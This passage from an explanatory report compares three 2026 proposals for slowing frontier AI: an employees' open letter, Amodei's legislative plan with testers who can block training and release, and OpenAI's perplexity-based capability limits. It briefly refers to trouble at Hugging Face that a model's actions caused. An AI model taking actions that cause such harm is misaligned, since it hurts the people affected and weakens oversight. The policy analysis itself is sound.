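Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, which also led both firms in the earlier insurance example to skip their reviews. The letter asked the American government to help prepare a way out of the dilemma, but did not itself resolve it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that this preparation has to be done early because a crisis would leave no time for it. OpenAI endorsed the effort and accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI down.

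Amodei's plan of 30 November would bind every company at or near the frontier by law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts:

- companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
- the government or licensed testers would test models and could block both training and release;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do;
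- companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one;
- companies could not train or release models above certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

This is much stronger than the draft Anthropic circulated in October. The testers' power to block would amount to an external release gate that also covered training. Federal law would set a minimum, so states could go further.

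Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, its capabilities researchers would do without the newest one for about 12 per cent of the time under Anthropic's rule, and for 50 to 75 per cent under the proposed law. Amodei calls the 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety and security work, an experiment and says it may be lengthened.

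Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). So a company can hold back a release on its own, but it seems willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants every company to accept the same limits so that careful ones don't fall behind. It says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive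 cost".

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, this is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. A lower score is better, and a perfect model would score 1.

Perplexity takes little work to measure and doesn't need a new test for each ability. But a model that has already seen the test text will score too well, so somebody would have to keep the text secret. Companies would also have to use the same text and count words in the same way. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at working alone without making it better at predicting text, and a model's actions, not its predictions, caused the trouble at Hugging Face. Perplexity could therefore miss the abilities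 that most need a limit.

The three proposals leave different things unsettled:

| | Threshold | Who checks | If a company breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | Tools still to be developed | Not addressed |
| Amodei's plan | Levels of ability tied to safety, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Government can block training or release |
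| OpenAI's proposal | Perplexity, with no first limit yet | Nobody named | No penalty named |

In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI gives a principle for the first limit, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. But a company could endorse the proposal today without changing anything it does.

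Amodei's plan has an enforcer, but its effect would still depend heavily on definitions. If a wait applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, companies have a reason to release many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. The wait also governs research inside a company, which customers and rivals can't see. Embedded evaluators could check it, so agreements to wait may depend on giving outsiders much better access than OpenAI's assessors have now.

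An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. One 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter to a half of that lead, and probably less, because people would keep working with help from older models. Repeated waits could use up the rest. Amodei therefore wants both tighter controls on chip exports and cooperation with China on safety, although the controls may make cooperation harder to negotiate.
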